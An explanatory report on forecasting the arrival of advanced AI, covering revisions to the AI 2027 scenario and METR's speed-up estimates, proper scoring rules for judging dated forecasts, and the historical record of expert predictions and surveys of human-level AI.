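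Their main measure was a score that combines the results of Anthropic's models on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and rose by about 29 a year from October 2025. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

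METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The result is sensitive to both inputs. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Its firmer claim about the cause is that AI is likely responsible for most of the acceleration.

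| Current pace compared with the old pace | If AI caused 50% of the extra | If AI caused 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 2.6x |

The simulated median of February 2027 comes from one cell of this table. The group's looser conclusion, that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, depends less on that cell, because several simpler projections also pointed to 2027. One extrapolated a chart of how much of Anthropic's research work AI had automated, and gave late 2027. Another extrapolated the growth in speed-up per point of test score, and gave July or December 2027. But most of these methods draw on Anthropic's staff surveys, automation chart or test scores, so an error in the company's assessment of itself could affect several at once.

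The update's most quoted line was that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group got this figure by using its model to reproduce the scenario's trend, and found that the trend reached 1.7x around April 2027. In August the same group had judged that real-world progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and that research speed-up was lagging further behind than most other measures. METR dated the faster progress from October 2025, so a good part of the November revision came from new information about the previous year rather than from progress in the three months since August.

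The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed a weaker speed-up before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that correction went too far, and the forecasters seem to have first overestimated the speed-up and then underestimated it. The November post lists possible reasons for the second error but says the group could not reach strong conclusions.

Outsiders can check only part of this. There is a public chart behind the 1.9x figure, but much less public evidence for the 80% and therefore for the 1.7x. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The removed evidence included the details behind METR's confidence that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who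 thought the report was "missing too much" and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

Other data point to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's task-length chart would predict. Naam and METR could both be right, because METR measured well-specified tests, where AI does best, and real work is messier. But an AI that replaces human researchers has to do the messy work too, so Naam's data are a reason to put SAR later than the test scores alone suggest. Naam couldn't make the same comparison for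 Anthropic, which hasn't released such detailed data.

### Officials and the 2025 delays

*AI 2027* had a political audience from the start. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025 when discussing an AI arms race with China. That attention made the revised, later dates politically useful to people who thought the warnings were overblown.

In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5 disappointed many observers, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively disproved it.

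Slower progress in 2025 was evidence for later dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland treated it that way. It couldn't disprove a forecast that put most of its probability after 2025, and the scenario itself describes only clumsy AI agents in mid-2025. At the end of August 2025, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029, which is still close enough to matter to a government that needs years to pass a law or build an institution. An official who takes the later date to mean "not soon" is revising much further than Kokotajlo did.

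### Do moving dates escape refutation?

A skeptic wrote in the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027* that they looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. One of AI 2027's authors replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027, and asked for the skeptic's own median. The reply was accurate, but a critic could understandably find it maddening, because the authors put 2027 in the title, got the attention that a specific and alarming year brings, and could then say they had never expected the scenario to happen that soon.

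In the April 2025 forecast behind AI 2027's title, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Suppose a skeptic gave 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favors Kokotajlo by 40 to 5, or eight to one. If it doesn't, the result favors the skeptic by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to one, which counts only mildly against Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo later moved the median to December 2030, but readers can still judge the April 2025 forecast by its original 40%.

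The complaint about the choice of the mode is stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues respond that they stated their uncertainty, and they did, in the launch post and in several places in the scenario. But many more people hear a title than read a launch post. The authors didn't add their clarifying note to the top of the scenario until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, when the misreading was already well established. A sentence there in April giving the 40% would have prevented most of the misreading without hurting the story.

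The authors also defend their revisions by pointing out that they have gone in both directions. This rules out the crudest kind of evasion, which is to postpone the date each time it approaches. It doesn't show good judgment, since a forecaster who overreacts to every headline also revises in both directions. The reasons for a revision matter more than its direction, and the evidence behind most of the group's subsequent revisions supported the direction they took. The group moved its dates later after disappointing models and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and earlier after fast progress on coding.

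### Did the November update come too late?

Zvi thinks the November updates were in the right direction but should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for some time, and Zvi asks what anyone expected METR to find inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Zvi adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

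The August formula is better evidence for this criticism than anything in Zvi's posts. The group already had the staff survey with 4x uplift and a doubling time of about 3.5 months based on such surveys. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an Automated Coder in about nine months, around May 2027. Kokotajlo chose 2x and 5 months instead, which gave a date a year later. In April the group had also noted that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than it did, but gave their views little weight.

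Kokotajlo had reasons to discount the employee surveys. People who work at an AI company may overrate their product, and programmers in the 2025 trial had been wrong about how much AI helped them. Findings from an outside team with access to internal data are better evidence than a survey of employees, so a forecaster who waits for them isn't necessarily slow. But the size of the jump suggests that the discount was too large. A forecaster who took seriously the possibility that the surveys were roughly right should have given a 1.7x speed-up a much higher probability than the 4% or less in the August models.

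Zvi was still less confident of SAR in 2027 than the group was, which limits this point. If the redacted evidence turns out to be weaker than METR believed, the caution in August will look more justified than the jump in November.

### Telling revision from evasion

Honest forecasters keep their old numbers where people can find them. The AI Futures Project does this well. Its public record goes back to 2018 and includes guesses made on a forecasting site, and it dated the note it added to *AI 2027*. An evasive forecaster describes an old forecast more vaguely as its date approaches, until nobody can say what would have counted as a miss.

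A revision should also rest on evidence that could have moved the forecast the other way. In spring 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that if the length of tasks AI can complete was really growing faster, this would be clear by the summer and the timelines would shorten. That August the median moved later instead. Saying beforehand which result would move the forecast, and in which direction, makes it much harder to find a convenient reason afterwards.

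A record of forecast revisions should list corrections to the model separately from news about AI. When titotal's criticisms led to corrections that moved the date later, anyone who had relied on the April forecast needed to know that it had partly rested on a mistake. A group that reported every correction as "new evidence" would look well calibrated while its models kept failing. Lifland mostly separates the two in his log of reasons, but he combines them in the July 2025 entry and doesn't say how much each contributed.

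The group's weakest point is that it changed what it was forecasting. Its main milestone went from superhuman coder to Automated Coder to SAR, and the forecasts became conditional in August 2026. Each change had a sensible motive, but together they make it hard to tell how much the forecast moved between April 2025 and November 2026. A forecaster who changes milestones can report the old one alongside the new one for at least one round, as a statistical agency does when it changes how it measures inflation. The November post would also have been easier to check if its summary had given each author's chance of SAR by the end of 2027 next to the word "likely".

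The new condition will matter most if 2027 ends without SAR. The forecasters could then say that the forecast never applied because governments or companies had deliberately slowed down. That would be a fair defense if the whole industry had paused, but not if a few product launches had been delayed. The forecasters can avoid this dispute by saying now how large a slowdown would count as "substantial".

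## How to score a forecast before and after its date

Suppose forecaster A, like Kokotajlo, gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and forecaster B, like the imagined skeptic, gives 5%. Arrival by then would favor A by eight to one, while non-arrival would favor B by only about 1.6 to one. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should move to 89% trust in A if AGI arrives by then, but only to 61% trust in B if it doesn't.

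A scoring rule measures how well a forecast's stated probability matched the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured in bits. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, and most recent papers use the same convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

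| Outcome | Rule | A (40%) | B (5%) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by end of 2027 | Brier | 0.36 | 0.90 | A, by 0.54 |
| Arrival by end of 2027 | Logarithmic | 1.32 bits | 4.32 bits | A, by 3.00 bits |
| No arrival | Brier | 0.16 | 0.0025 | B, by 0.16 |
| No arrival | Logarithmic | 0.74 bits | 0.07 bits | B, by 0.66 bits |

B is close to certain, so B risks a large loss for a small and likely gain.

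Both rules are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines this to mean that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes 40% and reports r expects a Brier score of 0.4(1 − r)² + 0.6r², which is lowest at r = 40%. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be 0.4(1 − r) + 0.6r = 0.4 + 0.2r. That is lowest at r = 0, so this forecaster would score best by saying that AGI certainly won't arrive.

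Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose A gives an event a 40% chance, B gives it 5%, and the true chance is 20%. B has the better expected Brier score (0.18 to A's 0.20, where lower is better), but A has the better expected logarithmic score (0.85 bits to B's 0.92), because the logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they turn out wrong. Graders should therefore choose the rule before they know the outcome.

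### What a passed mode or median shows

In the made-up forecast at the start of this report, 2028 is the most likely arrival year, but the forecaster gives a 72% chance of no arrival by the end of that year. If nothing has arrived by then, even a rival who was certain of that outcome gains an advantage of only 1/0.72, or about 1.4 to one.

If the predicted AI has not arrived by a forecast's median date, the forecast loses one bit under a logarithmic score, because it gave that outcome a 50% chance. This evidence can favor a rival forecast by at most two to one, and only if the rival gave arrival by that date no chance. If the AI has still not arrived by the 90th percentile date, the limit rises to ten to one, which starts to be serious evidence.

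Repeated misses count against a forecaster, but they count for less when the forecast windows overlap. If someone says every January that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, and ten years pass without it, they will seem to have missed about ten times. But ten years contain only five separate two-year windows, so the chance of this record under the forecaster's own numbers is 1 in 32. That is strong evidence against the forecaster, though far weaker than the 1 in 1,024 that ten independent misses would give.

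### Scoring stated percentiles

A single probability uses only one point of a forecast. When forecasters publish percentiles, a grader can use the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. For a percentile with level α (0.1 for the 10th), a stated date q and an arrival date t, the loss is

- α × (t − q) if arrival comes after the stated date
- (1 − α) × (q − t) if arrival comes before it.

For a 10th percentile forecast, moving the stated date a year later raises the loss by up to 0.9 if arrival comes before the new date and lowers it by 0.1 if arrival comes after. These effects balance when the chance of an earlier arrival is 10%, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the 10th percentile they actually believe.

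Now let A and B each publish three percentiles at the start of 2026, and suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030.

| Percentile | A's date | A's loss | B's date | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | End of 2026 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | End of 2029 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 50th | End of 2028 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | End of 2040 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| 90th | End of 2040 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | End of 2075 | 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 |
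| Total | | 2.4 | | 9.6 |

Almost half of B's loss comes from a guess about 2075. A would win this comparison for any arrival up to early 2038, although the halfway point between the two medians is the end of 2034. This is because the loss also increases with the width of the forecast, and A's 80% interval covers 14 years while B's covers 46. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, make this explicit in the interval score, which equals the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the interval. They wanted a method for COVID-19 forecasts, which teams submitted as a median and a set of intervals.

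### Scoring the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses every date. If F(x) is the forecast's cumulative probability at date x, and 1(x ≥ t) is 0 before the arrival date t and 1 from then on, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ t))² dx.

This is a Brier score for "arrival by date x", added up over all values of x. The score is in years, and it equals the absolute error for a forecast that names a single date with certainty. The next table approximates it with one Brier score per year, again for an arrival at the end of 2030.

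| By the end of | A | B | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2027 | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2028 | 50% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2029 | 54% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 58% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 2031 | 62% | 17% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 2032 | 65% | 21% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2033 | 68% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 1.26 | 2.63 |

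B is far ahead through 2029. AGI's arrival then resolves all the later rows at once, and A wins. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2033, B would win by 0.17 to 2.32.

The table needs a last year because the full integral can be infinite. If a forecaster gives 5% to "never", their cumulative probability stays 5 points short of 100%, which adds 0.0025 to the score for every further year.

The logarithmic score for the same arrival is 4.6 bits for both A and B, because both gave 4% to the year 2030. This score depends only on the probability given to what happened, while the CRPS also gives credit for nearby dates. Bracher and colleagues show the same difference with two forecasts of a case count that turned out to be 190. The logarithmic score favored a forecast centered on 60, because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. An interval-based score favored one centered on 80,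 because it was closer. They argue that closeness suits decisions such as how many hospital beds to prepare. The same reasoning applies to AI policy, where a forecast that is two years off is much more useful than one that is twenty years off.

Giving credit for near misses can make a scoring rule improper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. A US influenza forecasting contest once had this problem because it tried to reward practical accuracy by counting probability placed near the correct answer as well as on it. Counting an AI forecast as "right" if the event comes within a year of the named date has the same flaw.

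### Which single date each penalty rewards

Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival in 2027, 30% to 2030 and 30% to 2040, and must name one year. The mode is 2027, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2032.

| Year named | Chance of missing the exact year | Expected error in years | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | **60%** | 4.8 | 53.4 |
| 2030 | 70% | **4.2** | 33.6 |
| 2032 | 100% | 5.0 | **30.4** |

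The best answer depends on how errors are penalized. If a grader asks for a "best guess" and chooses the penalty afterwards, the score partly measures how well the forecaster guessed the penalty.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that an uninformed forecaster can beat an informed one under some error measures. In a simulation of 100,000 daily asset values, one forecaster knew the process that generated the values and reported the correct mean each day. A second always forecast 5, and a third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster won under squared error. The third won narrowly under absolute error and easily under percentage error. The second won when the grader divided the error by the forecast instead of by the outcome.

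Percentage error favors short answers, although it does reflect that being two years off matters more when the wait is three years than when it is thirty. In the lognormal example, where the forecaster's median wait is 4 years, the best answer under percentage error is 1.2 years by Gneiting's formula. It is 13.4 years if the grader divides the error by the forecast instead of by the actual wait.

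Counting exact hits works for scoring the mode when forecasts name calendar years, but not when time is continuous, because almost nobody will name the exact moment of arrival. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no penalty reliably makes the mode of a continuous distribution the best forecast to report, even if the distribution has only one peak. A grader can therefore score "the most likely date" only after dividing time into bins.

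### Scoring while the milestone is still in the future

Statisticians in medicine often have to score survival forecasts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, handle this by cutting the forecast off at the same date as the observations and scoring what remains. If an AI milestone hasn't arrived by date c, the logarithmic score becomes −log(1 − F(c)), the CRPS becomes the integral of F(x)² up to c, and a stated percentile receives no penalty unless its date has passed.

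If there is no arrival by the end of 2029, this gives A 1.12 bits and B 0.15 bits. The table of squared errors gives them 0.71 and 0.02. Both scores ignore what A and B forecast for the 2030s, so a forecaster who matched B's curve through 2029 and then put the median at 2100 would get the same scores as B.

B's lead at that point also needs careful interpretation, because until the milestone arrives, whoever gave it less probability scores better each year, and someone who gave it zero has a perfect score. The rule is fair on average only because that person would receive a large penalty if the milestone arrived. A ranking of AI forecasters made before then leaves out the outcomes in which the skeptics lose.

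It is also a mistake to fill in the unknown outcome from the forecast being scored, for instance by assuming that the milestone will arrive when the forecaster expects it. In experiments by Jonkers and colleagues, scores weighted using the forecast under evaluation sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

Their method assumes that the reason grading stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. This is reasonable if everyone agrees in advance to grade on December 31, 2027. It fails if governments halt AI development because AGI looks close. Grading would then stop just before AGI would have arrived, so A would keep the penalties for the earlier years without AGI but get no credit for predicting its arrival. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so this may become a practical problem.

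### One arrival and many related questions

A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can measure calibration on it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who do well on short-term, precise questions may not do well on long-term, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

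Other questions can help, but it takes many of them to separate forecasters who give similar probabilities. If the true probability of each event is 40%, as A says, and a rival says 30%, A gains an average of only 0.03 bits per question. A 20-to-one advantage would typically take about 130 independent questions. If the rival said 5%, five or six would be enough.

Questions about AI are rarely independent. If the errors on 15 predictions have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as the average of two independent predictions (15 divided by 1 + 14 × 0.5). This problem arose in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where 7 of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The group averaged within each category first so that computing power didn't dominate the result, but a surprise such as a chip shortage could still affect several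 categories together. Bracher and colleagues point out that the usual statistical test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on each other in this way.

### Disputes about whether the milestone arrived

Even a forecast about a mathematics contest can be hard to judge. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In the comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, people disagreed about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before that summer's contest. The formal challenge they started from also required the AI to be open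 source, which Yudkowsky thought could make the answer "no" even if the capability existed. The market eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano agreed.

AI milestones leave much more room for argument. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, for example, depends on which of two losses a company would prefer, and no company is likely to test that by dismissing its researchers. Smaller predictions are also open to argument. *AI 2027* said companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that the group had never said how often that was.

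An exact measure can prevent arguments about whether a forecast came true, yet fail to capture what the forecast was about. Lifland and colleagues used one survey to measure how much the public was thinking about AI, and their prediction of its result was their largest error. They thought the survey was more likely to be at fault than their prediction, because AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after seeing the result can't claim credit for a testable prediction. It is safer to name a judge and a backup measure in advance.

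### Interim predictions

Since the final milestone may be years away, forecasters can bet on a question that will be settled sooner. Yudkowsky gave gold at the olympiad a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. Gold put Yudkowsky one bit ahead because his probability was twice Christiano's. Failure would have put Christiano only about an eighth of a bit ahead, because his 92% for that outcome was barely more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

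In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives gold an 8% chance must then lower that probability to about 23.7% if the AI doesn't win gold, a change too small to notice. Stating the effect beforehand is good practice because it stops both sides from deciding later how much the test mattered.

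Christiano also acknowledged that the bet mostly tested an intuition about theorem proving, a field in which he had never worked, and provided little evidence about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. The two had looked for a sharper disagreement on the larger questions but found none that would resolve in time. One commenter thought that observers should shift their trust by a factor of 1.05 after a gold medal, instead of the factor of 2 that the probabilities alone imply.

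An interim test can also fail to separate people who disagree about the final date. If A gives 60% to AI completing month-long software projects by the end of 2026, and B gives 20%, success favors A by three to one. But another skeptic may also say 60%, because they expect fast progress in coding but think poor research judgment will hold AI back for another decade. Success then does not favor A over this skeptic, although their final dates are ten years apart. The best interim questions are about the step on which the forecasters disagree, which in this case is research judgment.

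The AI Futures Project's own model had an interim test in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up that even the model's most aggressive version had given a probability of less than 4%. Taken at face value, that carries a penalty of more than 4.6 bits, several times the penalty when a forecast's median date passes without the event. The result is good evidence that the August model was wrong about the present, but weaker evidence about 2027, because the later dates depend on how quickly the speed-up grows from here and the measurement was uncertain.

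### Comparison with a simple trend

A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that AI would improve deserves little credit for being right. A fairer test compares the forecast with a simple rule available on the same day, such as extending the trend of the past few years. Graders can report 1 − (forecaster's loss ÷ trend's loss), which is positive if the forecaster beat the trend and negative if the forecaster did worse.

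Forecasters also have to specify the trend in advance. If AI can complete one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every seven months, the long-run rate since 2019, it will reach about 11 hours in two years. If it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, it will reach 64 hours. Either outcome could be described as "simply continuing the trend". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his own "continuation of trend" figures from March 2025 had underestimated the pace of progress.

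Beating a trend shows skill at predicting the measured quantity. It is evidence about the date of AGI only if we know what level of that quantity corresponds to AGI, and nobody knows that level for task length.

### Progress as a fraction of a scenario's pace

A grader can also check a detailed scenario by measuring how fast the world is moving through it. The grader finds the point in the scenario that matches today's world and divides the scenario time covered by the real time elapsed. If the world after 12 months looks like the scenario's ninth month, the pace is 75%. The grader then divides the scenario's original wait until the forecast event by this pace to get a new date.

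In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 moves the takeoff to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

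The calculation is simple, but the result depends on how the predictions are averaged and which trajectory is used for comparison. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% of the scenario's and the median was 84%, while averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. The takeoff would begin around May 2027 at 84% and around April 2028 at 58%. The length of tasks AI can complete grew at 104% or 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on whether the group used a typical trajectory from its old model or the one it had originally published, which contained an error.

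Revising the estimate of where progress started can also distort the measured pace. The AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of that year, the actual speed-up had risen to about the level the group had first assumed for early 2025, so a year of real progress counted as almost none. In a reply to a reader, the group said this arguably graded *AI 2027* too harshly.

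Even an exact pace would measure progress against the scenario, which was faster than its authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median was about a year later than the scenario, so steady progress toward his median would have been roughly 70% of the scenario's pace. Steady progress toward Lifland's median of 2031 would have been about 36%. A grade of 65% was therefore close to what Kokotajlo had expected and well ahead of what Lifland had expected.

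The pace is also unlikely to stay constant. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff implied by the 65% pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and progress before that stage is weak evidence of how strong that effect will be. Zvi also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift its arrival dates.

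The pace can change within months. In August 2026, overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The November estimate of AI's speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, or about 125% of its pace on that one measure. Early in the year, the group had guessed that even with data through December, it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

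## The record of predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. Three of the earlier predictions about AI proved too early. Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would convince about 30% of its questioners that it was human. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the conference among its case studies. In 2011 another forecaster expected AI to be replacing scientists within a decade.

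Famous failed predictions are a poor sample for judging forecasters in general, because people remember a prediction partly for how badly it failed. A representative sample would also include forgotten predictions.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the best-known collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

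Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor named one. If the only date was for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without adjustment because the list had about as many of each. The "median" dates therefore mix real medians with best guesses and deadlines, which can be years apart even for one forecaster.

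The predictions commonly differed by fifty years, but many fell in the same range. Of the 62 predictions labeled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labeled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala called the 34% figure weak evidence that experts favor that range. One popular explanation is that predictors choose a date about 20 years off because it makes their work sound relevant without the risk of being embarrassed during their career. Another is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support the second explanation, since only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespan could be estimated fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

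The study's most quoted conclusion was that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 older predictions that had already failed. The resemblance to failed predictions is little evidence that the other predictions will fail, because the failed group could not include long waits. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 42 years away.

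### The mislabeled column

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert, but it had one for how each person had reached their date. One of the eight possible entries in that column was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition without other reasons. That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper that made the comparison.

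Because of an error in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), an AI researcher who used a model counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three other people appeared in both groups. Katja Grace of AI Impacts was able to find the error because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

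Armstrong then redid the comparison with people sorted by what they did.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ, with people who work on AI giving earlier dates than outsiders and people who work specifically on AGI giving the earliest. That could be because people in the field know more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, and Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

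After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely, and some clustering remains except among "everyone else". The claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates no longer holds. The original study could not measure whether expertise makes the dates more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived.

The collection also seems to have counted a whole survey as a single entry, giving it the same weight as one person's public prediction. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed people in the field, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. His survey covered roughly ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. The usual story that early AI researchers all expected thinking machines within a few years comes from those who made public predictions.

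### Surveys from 2012 to 2024

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people who would not have volunteered a date. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. The next table lists the larger recent ones. The 2012–13 figures come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the latest respondent count comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

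| Survey taken | Respondents | Date of a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040–2050 | About 27–37 |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, AI Impacts | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The AI Impacts rows all use the HLMI definition. The 2019 milestone was less demanding, so its date should have been earlier than that of a comparable HLMI forecast. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

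Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' median date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060, although six years without HLMI should by themselves have moved it later. For a lognormal forecast with a median of 45 years and the same spread as in the earlier examples, that effect would add about two years to the date. The news in that period, which included GPT-3, therefore moved the date about three years earlier.

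The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers. Question format doesn't explain the shift either. The 2023 respondents who answered with probabilities, the format that gives later dates, still put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

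Their forecasts for full automation of labor had been much less steady, moving from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023. Between the first two surveys, researchers' forecast for every occupation moved 28 years later while their forecast for every task moved a year earlier. It's hard to think of news about AI that would justify both changes, so some of the movement in these dates must be noise, particularly for events that respondents place more than a century away.

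Most of these surveys question different people each time, so they can't show how individuals change their minds. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who had answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined HLMI forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the result gives no sign that researchers' forecasts were steadily getting earlier before large language models became well known.

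### Tasks that came early and late

The surveys that asked about HLMI, which may be decades away, also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be graded. Levermore (2023) scored the ones from 2016. The median forecasts implied that AI should have reached nine of the milestones by early 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been 0.26 if the experts had made every wait 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if they had made every wait shorter by the same factor.

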